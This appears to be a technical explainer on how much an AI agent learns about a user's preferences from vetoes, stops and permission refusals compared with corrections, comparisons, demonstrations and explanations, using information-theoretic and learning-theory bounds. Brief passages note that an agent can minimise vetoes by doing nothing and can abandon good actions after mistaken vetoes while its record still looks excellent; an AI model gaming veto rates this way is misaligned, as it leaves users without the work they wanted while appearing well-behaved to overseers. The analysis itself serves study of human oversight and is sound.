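# How much an agent can learn from vetoes alone, compared with richer feedback

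## What a veto tells an agent, and what other feedback tells it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that takes a series of actions toward some end, such as driving a car, tidying a kitchen or booking a trip. Designers can rarely write down in advance everything the agent's user wants, so the agent has to learn much of it from the user's reactions. The simplest reaction is a veto, which stops or refuses something the agent does or proposes without indicating what to do instead. Pressing a stop button is a veto, and so is choosing "deny" when a program asks for permission. Under veto-only oversight, the agent receives only vetoes and silence. The person or system that watches the agent and may veto is called the overseer, or usually the teacher when the purpose is instruction.

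An overseer can prevent a bad action by vetoing it, which takes little effort and doesn't require knowing how to do the task better. How much the veto teaches the agent about the overseer's values depends heavily on what other feedback the overseer could have sent.

### One bad booking and five replies

Suppose an assistant books travel for Ana, whose preferences it does not know. She needs to fly from Lisbon to Berlin on Tuesday. The assistant proposes a 6:10 flight with one connection for €140. Ana cannot be on it because she takes her daughter to school in the morning. She would happily pay €35 more to leave later, and she doesn't mind the connection.

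Suppose Ana refuses without giving a reason. The assistant now knows that she prefers no booking to this one. She may object to the hour, the connection, the price or the airline, or she may have decided not to go.

Ana could instead give a correction, which changes what the agent did or proposed into something better. For example, she replaces the 6:10 flight in the draft with the 10:40, which has the same airline and connection and costs €175. The assistant can compare the two versions to see what she changed and what she kept. In a demonstration, she does the task herself, booking from the airline's list of forty flights while the assistant observes. In a comparison, the assistant shows her two itineraries and she says which is better. In an explanation, she says in words what was wrong or why: "Nothing before ten on school days, I do the school run." This also applies to next month's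 trip and to train journeys, and it still allows early departures during the school holidays.

Researchers use flight booking as a test bed. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), users describe in words which of three flights they want, and a booking agent must infer their preferences among flights it hasn't seen. The task in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) is harder. The agent may ask questions or show one or two itineraries, and must then write conditions that admit every itinerary the user would accept, including ones that never came up. Ana's refusal ruled out the 6:10 on Tuesday but did little to help the agent write such conditions.

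The five replies overlap slightly. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes comparisons as evaluative, since they only grade behaviour, and corrections as instructive. A veto is also evaluative, but it grades only one behaviour. Language can be evaluative or instructive, and a teacher who types "no, wrong" has given little more than a veto. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a teaching game. Of the episodes, 63% contained words that merely evaluated (such as "good job"), 34% contained descriptions of what was desirable, and 6% contained commands.

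Robotics research uses a broader term, intervention, for any act by which an overseer interrupts an agent, whether or not it shows the agent what to do. Grabbing the steering wheel and hitting the stop button are both interventions, but only grabbing the wheel shows the agent what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) makes the same point about stops, which mark behaviour that should not continue but leave open what should replace it. Even when an overseer does give an example, it is not always a good one. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and the actions they substituted were better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

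### Refusing, stopping and marking

People say "no" to agents at three different moments, and silence means something different at each.

An overseer can veto an action before it happens through a permission prompt, in which the agent asks for approval of one action and the overseer answers yes or no. If Ana doesn't answer when her assistant asks to book a flight, the assistant doesn't book it and learns almost nothing about her taste in flights, because she may be asleep. Designers can instead have the agent act unless the overseer objects ("I will book this at noon unless you object"). Silence then counts as consent, at least from someone who read the message.

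An emergency stop is a veto that halts a run already under way. The agent continues by default, so each moment without a stop is slight evidence that it is doing well. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a driving algorithm. A human expert watches a robot car and takes the wheel when it goes wrong. The algorithm labels everything up to shortly before the takeover "good enough", and the last stretch before it bad. The designer has to choose how long that last stretch is, because the timing of the takeover doesn't show which action caused the trouble.

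An agent that receives no veto can conclude at most that its behaviour was good enough, not that it was good. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* models a person who intervenes only when her own action would improve on the one she expects from the robot by enough to justify the effort or attention. If she doesn't intervene, the robot can infer that any improvement was too small to justify stepping in, but only if she was present and able to do so. Because she reacts to what she thinks the robot is about to do, a stop can also punish an action the robot never intended.

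The third moment comes after the run, when a teacher marks it good or bad. The mark can't prevent anything, so it is not strictly a veto, but it is just as short, and studies of feedback often treat the two alike. The meaning of silence here depends on the teacher's habits. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, point to dog trainers, who give treats freely and rarely punish. Their dogs can take the lack of a treat to mean "wrong", while the pupil of a teacher who only punishes can take silence to mean "right".

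In their model, μ₊ is the probability that a teacher stays silent after an action she judges correct, μ₋ is the same probability for an action she judges wrong, and ε is the probability that she misjudges an action. Silence then follows a correct action with probability (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋, and a wrong one with probability εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋. For a treat-giver with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, these probabilities are 0.14 and 0.86, so silence is about six times as likely after a wrong action. If the two μ values are swapped, silence is about six times as likely after a correct action, and so works as praise.

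The nearest human counterpart to veto-only oversight is a teacher who punishes errors and otherwise stays silent. Few people teach that way when they have a choice. Of the 227 training sessions that Loftin and colleagues classified, 125 were mostly rewards, 93 mixed rewards and punishments, 6 were mostly punishments, and in 3 the teacher hardly responded at all. Teachers can also change how they give feedback during training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that people judge an agent's actions relative to its current behavior, and they describe one strategy in which teachers praise the agent less as it improves. Late in training, silence may therefore mean that the agent has learned what the teacher wanted.

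### What the agent is trying to find out

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of an agent. For example, the assistant opens the search page, picks the 6:10 flight, fills in the form and pays. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. The reward function gives every trajectory a score that represents what the overseer wants, and the agent must infer this function. Researchers often assume that the score is a weighted sum of features, such as price, hour of departure and number of connections, so the agent only has to learn the weights. The flight task in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* has eight features.

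A hypothesis is one candidate account of what the overseer wants, for instance one setting of the weights. The prior is what the agent believes or tends to do before any feedback; the literature uses the word for both. The ideal flight assistant in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and revises those probabilities after every round. For Pronovost and colleagues, the prior is a policy, typically one the robot has already learned by imitation, and it may be sensible without containing any explicit belief.

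### Entropy and information gain

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an answer, in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If an overseer vetoes one proposal in ten, an agent can learn at most 0.47 bits from each reply, on average. This limit is the entropy of the reply, and it is low because the agent could usually guess that a proposal will be approved. The limit would be 1 bit if the overseer vetoed half of the proposals, and zero if the overseer approved all of them.

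An answer can also teach less than its entropy, and information gain measures what it does teach. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function after one piece of feedback:

information gain = H(before) − average of H(after), over the possible answers

An agent under rare but reliable vetoes is in much the same position as someone who draws a coin at random from a bag holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin, then tosses it once to learn which it is. A veto is like tails, and silence is like heads. Before the toss, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. Tails has a probability of one quarter and settles the matter. Heads has a probability of three quarters and only raises the probability of the two-headed coin to two thirds, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. On average 0.69 bits remain, so the toss gives 0.31 bits of information about the coin. The toss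 itself has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the other 0.5 bits are noise, because a fair coin can also land heads.

### Feedback as a choice

To calculate the information gain of a stop, the agent needs to know how likely Ana would be to press the button under each hypothesis. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply a formula that covers stops, corrections, demonstrations and several other kinds of feedback at once. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even where nobody laid the options out. Each option stands for a trajectory, and the person tends to choose the one with the higher reward:

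P(choice c | reward function r) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all options c′

Here r(c) is the reward of the trajectory that option c stands for. The formula is the same for every kind of feedback except for the set of options.

| Feedback | The options | What follows if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Halt now, or let the run continue | Halting here and then doing nothing is at least as good as finishing this run |
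| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The chosen one is at least as good as the other |
| Correction | Every adjustment she could have made to the agent's trajectory | Her adjusted version is at least as good as any other adjusted version |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have carried out | Hers is at least as good as all of them |
| Explanation | Every sentence she might have said | Trajectories that fit her sentence are on average at least as good as those that fit any other |

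Under this interpretation, an emergency stop is a comparison in which the human prefers that the agent do nothing from then on rather than continue. Refusing a permission prompt is the same comparison, made before the first step. The preferred option is always inaction, so neither kind of veto shows the agent a trajectory worth having.

The row on explanations also leaves out a useful inference. An agent that takes "do not go into the water" literally could obey by standing still. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and an agent that considers what else the person could have said will infer that they want something different. Likewise, if Ana had wanted the agent to book nothing at all, she would have said that instead of "nothing before ten".

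Researchers do not always agree on which options a person is choosing between. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume that the person sees the agent's whole plan and picks the best moment to end it. Say the assistant books a flight, then a hotel, then a rental car, and Ana stops it after the hotel. With the two options in the table, the assistant learns that Ana prefers the flight and hotel to the flight, hotel and car. Under Ghosal and colleagues' assumption, it also learns that she prefers the flight and hotel to the flight alone, and to no bookings. These extra conclusions hold only if Ana saw the whole plan and chose when to stop it, and not if she was slow to find the button.

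*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a correction more narrowly, as a choice between just two trajectories, the agent's and the improved one. A correction then yields a single inequality, as a stop does, whereas one demonstration yields many.

The remaining symbol, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit her chance of error falls toward zero. If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, she picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by considering a person who settles for "good enough". If you know only how far her choices fall short of the best on average, the formula gives the distribution that assumes nothing further. A larger average shortfall means a smaller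 β.

Many studies set β to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues argue that β should differ between demonstrations and comparisons, because a demonstration can be much harder to give well than an answer to a comparison. They also show that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. When a person chooses by mistake, the probability that the formula assigns to her choice under her true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the agent confidently treats the mistake as what she wanted.

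### One stop, worked through

The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after observing a choice. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that choice under the hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses about Ana, each with a prior of 50%: she minds early departures, or she wants the lowest fare. It has started to book the 6:10 and will finish unless she presses stop. If she stops it, the reward is 0 under both hypotheses. If it finishes the booking, the reward is −2 if she minds early departures and +1 if she wants the lowest fare. We set β = 1.

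If she minds early departures, she presses stop with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If she wants the lowest fare, the probability is 1 / (1 + e¹) = 0.27. When she presses stop, the assistant multiplies each probability by its prior of 0.5, which gives 0.44 and 0.135. After rescaling, it believes with 77% probability that she minds early departures. If she had let the booking go through, that probability would have been 14%. Her answer has an entropy of 0.98 bits, but the average information gain over both outcomes is 0.30 bits, because most of the answer is noise at this β.

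So an agent can learn from a stop. It did here because the two hypotheses led to different predictions about whether Ana would press the button. We can add a third hypothesis, that she minds connections, and start all three at a probability of one in three. Finishing the booking is worth −2 under this hypothesis too, so the stop is exactly as likely as under the first, and the agent cannot use it to tell the two apart.

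If she can correct the draft instead, she has three options: leave the 6:10 alone, switch to the 10:40 with a connection, or switch to a direct flight at 6:30. The last two have higher fares. A flight with the feature she minds is worth −2 to her, and one without it is worth +1. If she wants the lowest fare, the 6:10 is worth +1 and the other two are worth 0. She picks the 10:40.

| Hypothesis | Before | After the stop | After the correction |
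|---|---|---|---|
| Minds early departures | 33% | 43% | 78% |
| Minds connections | 33% | 43% | 4% |
| Wants the lowest fare | 33% | 13% | 18% |

Much of the gain comes from her passing over the direct flight, which someone who hated connections would have taken. On the narrower reading of Larian and colleagues, where she chooses only between the 6:10 and the 10:40, the figures after the correction would be 55%, 29% and 16%.

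An agent can also learn more from a stop when Ana could have given other feedback instead. If she could have corrected the draft but pressed stop, perhaps no correction would have helped. Jeon and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulated world where every available correction led the robot through lava, so the sensible choice was to switch it off. A robot that took into account that corrections were available became more certain that lava was bad than one that considered only the stop. An agent under veto-only oversight cannot reason this way, because its overseer had no other kind of feedback to choose.

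## How much information vetoes can carry: counting arguments

Ten yes-or-no answers can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways, so an agent can use them to distinguish at most 1,024 hypotheses, and fewer if nearly all the answers are the same. Counting the possible answers in this way gives a minimum number of proposals that holds for any agent, because the count does not depend on how the agent reasons.

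### The most that one answer can carry

For an overseer who vetoes a share p of an agent's proposals, the entropy formula becomes

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

To see why an answer cannot teach more than h(p), it helps to write information gain in a second form, as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues do in *Asking Easy Questions*, a study of how robots should choose what to ask people:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the hypothesis)

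Here H(answer) is h(p), and the subtracted term is the noise, which measures how unpredictable the answer would still be to someone who knew exactly what the overseer wanted. The noise is never negative, so the gain is at most h(p). If the overseer never errs, the noise is zero and the gain equals h(p).

An agent that starts with N equally likely hypotheses has log₂ N bits of uncertainty to remove. Each answer removes at most h(p) bits on average, so

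average number of proposals ≥ log₂ N / h(p)

The bound still holds when the chance of a veto varies between proposals, with p as the overall share of vetoes. For example, two answers with veto chances of 1% and 9% carry less information in total than two with chances of 5% each.

With 1,024 hypotheses there are 10 bits to find:

| Share of proposals vetoed | Most an answer carries on average (bits) | Proposals needed on average, at least | Bits from one veto | Bits from one approval |
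|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21 | 3.3 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 35 | 4.3 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124 | 6.6 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877 | 10.0 | 0.0014 |

People approve most of what deployed agents ask to do, so the lower rows are closer to ordinary use.

The last two columns use a standard measure of surprise, in which an event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits. A rare veto is therefore very informative. If Ana would veto a proposal under only 10 of the 1,024 hypotheses, her veto eliminates the other 1,014, whereas her approval eliminates only those 10. At a veto rate of 1%, about four fifths of everything the agent learns comes from the 1% of answers that are vetoes.

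This also means that learning slows as the agent gets better. Better proposals draw fewer vetoes, so p falls, and h(p) falls with it. The agent can keep p up only by proposing things it is unsure about, and then more of its proposals will be bad.

### Trading vetoes for proposals

Vetoes use up the overseer's patience, and an emergency stop may come after some damage is done, so a designer might want to cap the number of vetoes an agent may incur while it learns. We can work out how much such a cap would slow learning from the solution to an old puzzle about dropping eggs.

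In the egg-drop puzzle, someone has k identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a tall building from which an egg survives the fall. Only unbroken eggs can be dropped again. Parks and Wills (2022) give a short proof of how many drops are enough in *Two eggs any style*, and the proof applies directly if a veto takes the place of a broken egg.

Say Ana has a spending limit that her assistant doesn't know. It is a whole number of euros from 0 to 1,023, which makes 1,024 hypotheses. She approves any purchase up to the limit and vetoes anything above it. The assistant may make n proposals and incur at most k vetoes.

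Write each possible history as a string of n letters, V for a veto and A for an approval. If the assistant finishes early, or has used up its vetoes, fill the rest of the string with A's. Two different limits must lead to two different strings, because otherwise the assistant could not tell them apart. The number of strings with exactly i vetoes is C(n, i), the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. So n proposals with at most k vetoes can distinguish at most

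C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

hypotheses. The ceiling applies to any set of hypotheses, as long as the overseer answers consistently. For a simple limit like Ana's, where the hypotheses lie in a line, an assistant can actually reach it.

| Vetoes allowed | Proposals needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | no number is enough |
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 |

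With no vetoes allowed, the sum is 1 for every n, so an agent that proposes only what it knows Ana will approve learns nothing about her, however long it works.

With one veto allowed, the assistant has to raise its proposals one euro at a time, because if it skipped a price and then hit a veto, it could not go back to check the gap. This takes about 512 proposals on average. The entropy bound for the same veto rate, roughly one in 513, is 491 proposals, so the assistant wastes very few and is slow because almost every answer it gets is "yes".

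A second veto lets the assistant raise its proposals in larger steps. It proposes €45, then €89, then €132, with each step one euro smaller than the last. If Ana vetoes €132, the limit lies between €89 and €131, and the assistant goes up from €90 one euro at a time until she vetoes again or it reaches €131. Because the steps shrink, the worst case stays at 45 proposals wherever the first veto falls.

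Papadopoulos (2026) proves in *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* that when a cap of k vetoes binds, the number of proposals needed is within k of (N × k!)^(1/k), where N is the number of prices to test. For a million prices, this gives about 1,414 proposals with two vetoes and 182 with three. For a billion prices and five vetoes, the exact number is 166, compared with 30 if vetoes are unlimited.

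A cautious agent learns slowly, but most of the slowness comes from extreme caution. In Ana's case, raising the number of permitted vetoes from one to five cuts the worst case from 1,023 proposals to 11, and allowing five more only cuts it to 10.

The number of hypotheses an agent can distinguish also depends on whether approvals replenish its allowance of vetoes. Parks and Wills work out two variants of the puzzle, one in which every surviving egg restores the full supply and one in which every surviving egg earns an extra egg. In terms of vetoes, an agent with eight proposals and two vetoes can distinguish 37 hypotheses if the allowance is fixed, 88 if each approval restores the allowance, and 148 if each approval adds one veto to it. With no cap on vetoes, it could distinguish 256.

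### Halving the possibilities, and where that fails

An assistant allowed ten vetoes can use binary search. It first proposes €512. If Ana approves, her limit lies between €512 and €1,023, and if she vetoes, it lies between €0 and €511. Each further proposal halves the remaining range, so ten proposals are enough to find the limit.

In machine learning, this is called active learning, where the learner picks which examples to ask about. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) opens with the same kind of threshold problem. To bring its error rate below ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε answers if the examples are random, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if it chooses them. For an error rate of one in a thousand, choosing the examples reduces the number of answers needed from roughly a thousand to roughly ten.

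Active learning works so well here because each possible limit determines Ana's answer to every price, so a veto at €512 rules out €512 and every higher limit. Many preferences don't have this structure. Suppose Ana is having a wall painted and will accept only one shade from a chart of 1,024. Each veto now excludes only the shade proposed, so the assistant may collect 1,023 vetoes before it knows which shade she wants. On average it will make about 512 proposals.

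She can identify the shade with a single demonstration, by pointing at it. Her choice is one of 1,024 equally likely shades, so it carries all 10 bits.

Almost every proposal in this example gets a veto, as the assistant expected, so the first veto carries about 0.0014 bits. Approvals are rare here, and so they are the informative answer. Vetoes in the earlier table were informative for the same reason. An agent therefore learns as slowly from vetoes when it gets nearly everything wrong as it does when it gets nearly everything right.

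Dasgupta describes such cases as a star. At the centre is the hypothesis that one answer fits everything (here, that Ana dislikes every shade), and each spoke leads to a hypothesis with a single exception. A question eliminates one spoke, so N spokes need N questions. His general result depends on how well the available questions split the hypotheses. Of the pairs of hypotheses the learner still has to tell apart, let ρ be the share that a reasonably common question is sure to eliminate, whichever way the answer goes. The learner needs at least about 1/ρ answers, and some multiple of 1/ρ is enough, depending on how rich the set of hypotheses is. The value of ρ is one half for a spending limit and tiny for the paint chart.

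Most preferences lie somewhere between the limit and the chart. If Ana accepts flights that leave within some window of the day, the assistant has to propose a time inside the window before it can find the two edges by repeated halving. A four-hour window covers a sixth of the day, so random proposals take six tries on average to land in it. Finding each edge to the minute then takes at most eleven more. If she accepts only a particular ten minutes, landing in the window takes 144 tries on average, far more than the halving afterwards.

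One reply to this pessimism is that the initial search happens only once. *The true sample complexity of active learning* reports that, in the limit, choosing questions greatly reduces the number needed, often exponentially, in many problems where researchers had believed it did not help. That fits the flight example, where the agent eventually finds any fixed window and precision then improves quickly. It is less reassuring for the paint chart, where finding the right shade is the whole task.

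An agent can learn faster if it can ask better questions. Dasgupta gives a geometric example in which each ordinary question cuts off one spoke, but a small share τ of the questions are of another kind that cuts the set of hypotheses in half. A learner that uses those questions first regains its logarithmic speed, although it may have to look through about 1/τ candidate questions to find one. Likewise, if the assistant could ask Ana questions such as whether her shade is in the lighter half of the chart, ten answers would be enough, and each would still be a yes or no. Under veto-only oversight it can't ask such questions and can only propose to paint the wall a particular shade.

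### Comparisons also carry at most one bit

A comparison between two trajectories has two possible answers, just like a veto, so each answer can carry no more information than a veto can. Its advantage over a veto is in what the agent can ask about. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, note that a choice between two trajectories provides "at most one bit of information". Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, contrasts this with a demonstration, where the robot observes what the person does at every time step.

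If the shades on the paint chart run from light to dark, and Ana prefers whichever shade is nearer to the one she has in mind, the assistant can find her shade with ten comparisons, where vetoes might take 1,023. It can start by showing her shades 256 and 769. She would almost certainly veto either one, but if she prefers the lighter, her shade must be in the lighter half. Comparing two shades lets the assistant choose where to divide the chart, whereas a veto only compares one shade with doing nothing, which Ana prefers to nearly every shade.

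This works only if the person can answer the question. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues describe a robot that wants to know how fast to move, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but nobody can see the difference. They also prove that one popular method for choosing questions, which aims to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, has a solution in which the robot shows the user the same trajectory twice. The user then picks at random, so the answer has one bit of entropy but gives the robot no information about the user's preferences.

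The choice formula from the previous section shows how much the question matters. Suppose β = 1 and the reward is minus the distance from the speed the user wants. A user who wants 3 metres per second picks the nearer option only 55% of the time when choosing between 4.9 and 5.1, but 98% of the time when choosing between 1 and 9. Both questions divide the speeds at 5, and for each one the robot considers the two answers equally likely beforehand. Averaged over all the speeds she might want, the first question yields 0.007 bits and the second 0.76.

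A richer answer format raises the limit on how much information each answer can carry. Wilde and colleagues replace the two-way choice with a slider, so the user can show how much she prefers one trajectory to the other. With an ideal user, the robot learns from a choice only which side of a boundary the weights lie on. A slider position short of the end also fixes the size of the preference, which leaves a much smaller set of possible weights.

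Answering questions also takes the person's time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues show that a robot choosing its questions one by one should stop when the expected information from the best available question is less than the penalty for asking it. By that rule, an agent whose overseer vetoes 1% of its proposals should keep interrupting her only if the penalty for each interruption is less than 0.08 bits.

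### Overseers who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the overseer makes no mistakes. Real overseers let some unacceptable actions through and veto some acceptable ones. Let m be the probability that the overseer misses an unacceptable action, and f the probability that she vetoes an acceptable one.

We can model vetoes as what engineers call a noisy channel, where the symbol that comes out is sometimes the wrong one. The input is whether the action is acceptable, and the output is a veto or silence. When a channel has two symbols and the two kinds of error have different rates, it is a binary asymmetric channel. *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective* (2012) uses that model for neurons that fire when they shouldn't or stay quiet when they should fire.

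If a share b of the agent's proposals is unacceptable, the overseer vetoes a share v = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f, and each answer carries at most

I = h(v) − b × h(m) − (1 − b) × h(f)

As before, the information in the answer is its entropy minus the part that comes only from the overseer's unreliability.

The capacity of the channel is the largest value that I can take for any b. The calculation in *Efficient accessible bounds to the classical capacity of quantum channels* (2019) finds the best b by setting the slope of I to zero, and substituting it back gives

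C = log₂(1 + z) + [f × h(m) − (1 − m) × h(f)] / (1 − f − m)

where z = 2 to the power [h(f) − h(m)] / (1 − f − m).

When both error rates equal some e, the formula simplifies to 1 − h(e), the expression that *Coding in the Finite-Blocklength Regime* (2015) gives for a symmetric channel. An overseer who errs 10% of the time in both directions delivers at most 0.53 bits per answer. One who never vetoes a good action but misses half of the bad ones delivers at most 0.32 bits. With m = 20% and f = 5%, the capacity is 0.48 bits. The capacity drops to zero when f and m add up to one, because the overseer then vetoes good and bad actions equally often, for example by refusing one request in twenty without reading any of them.

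An agent reaches those capacities only if it mixes good and bad proposals in the best proportion, which is usually close to half and half. A competent agent makes few bad proposals, so it learns less from each answer. If m stays at 20% and f at 5%, but only 1% of proposals are unacceptable, the overseer vetoes 5.75% of proposals, and only 14% of her vetoes fall on bad actions. Each answer then carries at most 0.027 bits, so collecting 10 bits takes at least 375 proposals. With a perfect overseer, it would take 124. Someone who looked only at the veto rate and assumed that every veto was right would guess 32.

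In this setting, mistaken vetoes reduce the information in each answer more than missed ones do. Each answer would carry up to 0.060 bits if the overseer stopped vetoing good actions but still missed a fifth of the bad ones, and up to 0.042 bits if she caught every bad action but still vetoed 5% of the good ones. When bad proposals are rare, mistaken vetoes can outnumber correct ones even if the overseer vetoes only a small share of good actions.

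The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which would let an agent average them out by trying again. But an overseer who misunderstands a certain kind of action may well misjudge it every time, in which case the agent learns no more from its hundredth attempt than from its first.

### Actions the agent never tries

The agent's reaction to vetoes can also keep it from discovering mistaken ones. If it drops an action after a mistaken veto, it gets no more feedback on that action and never learns that the veto was wrong. Mistaken approvals are easier to correct because the agent repeats the action, which gives the overseer another chance to stop it.

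Losses from wrong vetoes accumulate. If an agent permanently gives up an action after one veto, and its overseer wrongly vetoes good actions 5% of the time, the chance that the agent still uses a given good action after n attempts is 0.95ⁿ. After fourteen attempts at each, it will on average have abandoned more than half of its good actions. Its record will still look excellent, because it rarely does anything the overseer objects to.

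Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, formalized this one-sidedness. Apples arrive one at a time, and some are rotten. The learner either tastes an apple and finds out whether it was good, or throws it away and finds out nothing. It makes a mistake whenever it tastes a rotten apple or discards a good one. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give spam filtering and parole as examples. A spam filter gets feedback from the user only on the messages it lets through, and nobody can find out whether a prisoner who stays in jail would have reoffended.

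For an agent under veto-only oversight, tasting means proposing the action or carrying it out. The overseer vetoes a bad attempt, but if the agent holds back, the overseer stays silent whether that was the right choice or a missed opportunity.

The remedy is to try some apples that look rotten. Take a learner that would make at most M₊ bad attempts and miss at most M₋ good opportunities if someone told it the truth every time. Now withhold the truth about everything it rejects, and have it try each rejected item anyway with a small probability q. Over T rounds, these tests cost at most qT extra bad attempts. Each kind of missed opportunity goes on for about 1/q rounds before a test exposes it, which costs about M₋/q. The sum is smallest when q = √(M₋/T), and the expected total is then at most

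M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

which is the bound that Raman and colleagues quote from the original work. Over 10,000 rounds with M₋ = 1 and M₊ = 0, the agent should test one rejected item in a hundred, and it should expect up to 200 mistakes. With full feedback it would have made one.

How much one-sided feedback hurts depends on the set of hypotheses. Raman and colleagues compare two sets. In the first, the overseer objects to exactly one thing out of infinitely many, so the agent can try everything, and the first veto identifies the one thing to avoid. In the second, she accepts exactly one thing out of infinitely many, as with Ana's paint but with an endless chart. An agent with full feedback would make at most one mistake on either set. With one-sided feedback, the number of mistakes on the second set grows with the square root of T.

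An adversary can prevent any agent from doing better on the second set. Over 10,000 rounds, it presents up to 100 different items, each 100 times in a row. If the agent is more likely than not to try an item at least once, the adversary makes that item unacceptable, and the agent makes at least half a mistake on it on average. Over 100 such items, that adds up to at least 50 expected mistakes. If the agent would probably never try an item, the adversary makes it the one acceptable item, and the agent probably misses all 100 chances, which also gives at least 50 expected mistakes.

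Raman and colleagues prove that when some hypothesis fits the overseer exactly, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a constant, grows as √T, or grows in proportion to T. With full feedback, the √T rate does not occur. For any finite set of hypotheses, the number of mistakes stays below a constant, but that constant may be large. In the earlier example of 1,024 shades with only one acceptable, it is 1,023 vetoes.

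One-sided feedback is nearly as good as full feedback when no hypothesis fits the overseer exactly, for instance because she is inconsistent. Even with full feedback, the number of extra mistakes the agent makes compared with the best hypothesis then grows roughly as √T, and one-sided feedback multiplies this by at most a logarithmic factor. So one-sided feedback increases mistakes the most, relative to full feedback, when the overseer is consistent and could have taught the agent quickly with full feedback.

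Some designers may dislike the idea of an agent that breaks its own rules at random, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that the randomness is unnecessary. A deterministic learner can learn every set of hypotheses that a randomised one can, with a mistake bound that grows as √(T log T), though it still has to try things that it expects to be bad.

*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) gives the learner more freedom by letting it see all n items in advance and choose the order in which to judge them. A company has similar freedom when it can choose whom to interview next and use what it learns from each interview to reassess the remaining applications. The number of mistakes can now grow at four rates: constant, at most logarithmic, roughly √n, and proportional to n. The harmful structure is again Dasgupta's star, with "nothing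 is acceptable" at the centre and a spoke for each hypothesis under which only one item is acceptable. If the hypotheses contain stars of unlimited size, the learner's mistakes still grow at least roughly as √n, even though it picks the order. If they don't, the growth is at most logarithmic.

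## What vetoes leave undecided however many there are

Often, two hypotheses would never lead the overseer to give different answers, a case the counts so far have left out. Suppose Ana makes no mistakes, and her assistant has proposed every flight from Lisbon to Berlin and recorded her answers. It knows which flights she prefers to no booking, but not which of them she likes best, because she approved both the 10:40 and the 14:15 and would approve both again if asked.

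If making no booking is worth 0 to her, the 10:40 might be worth 5 and the 14:15 worth 1, or the other way round. Both reward functions produce the same vetoes, however many proposals she reviews.

An assistant that learns only to avoid vetoes can also succeed by booking nothing. Pronovost and colleagues work out how much freedom vetoes leave an agent that acts over many steps, and how the agent uses it.

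### Policies as points

They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over steps t of γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. The factor (1 − γ) makes the values of d sum to one. The policy's average reward is the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a), so these values are enough to work out how well the policy does.

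In the simplest case, there is one state, and the agent can book the early flight, book the late flight, or do nothing. A policy gives each action a probability, and the three probabilities add up to one, so each policy is a point in a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always takes the same action. With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. This holds if the agent can mix its actions in any proportions. A neural network that can express only some policies may give a less regular shape, so the argument is an idealisation for such agents.

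Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the overseer vetoes action a in state s. The policy's veto rate is the sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a), which changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the polytope. The policies with the lowest veto rate therefore form a face of the polytope, which can be a corner, an edge or some larger flat part. If Ana vetoes only the early flight, the face is the edge from "always book the late flight" to "always do nothing", and every policy on it has a veto rate of zero.

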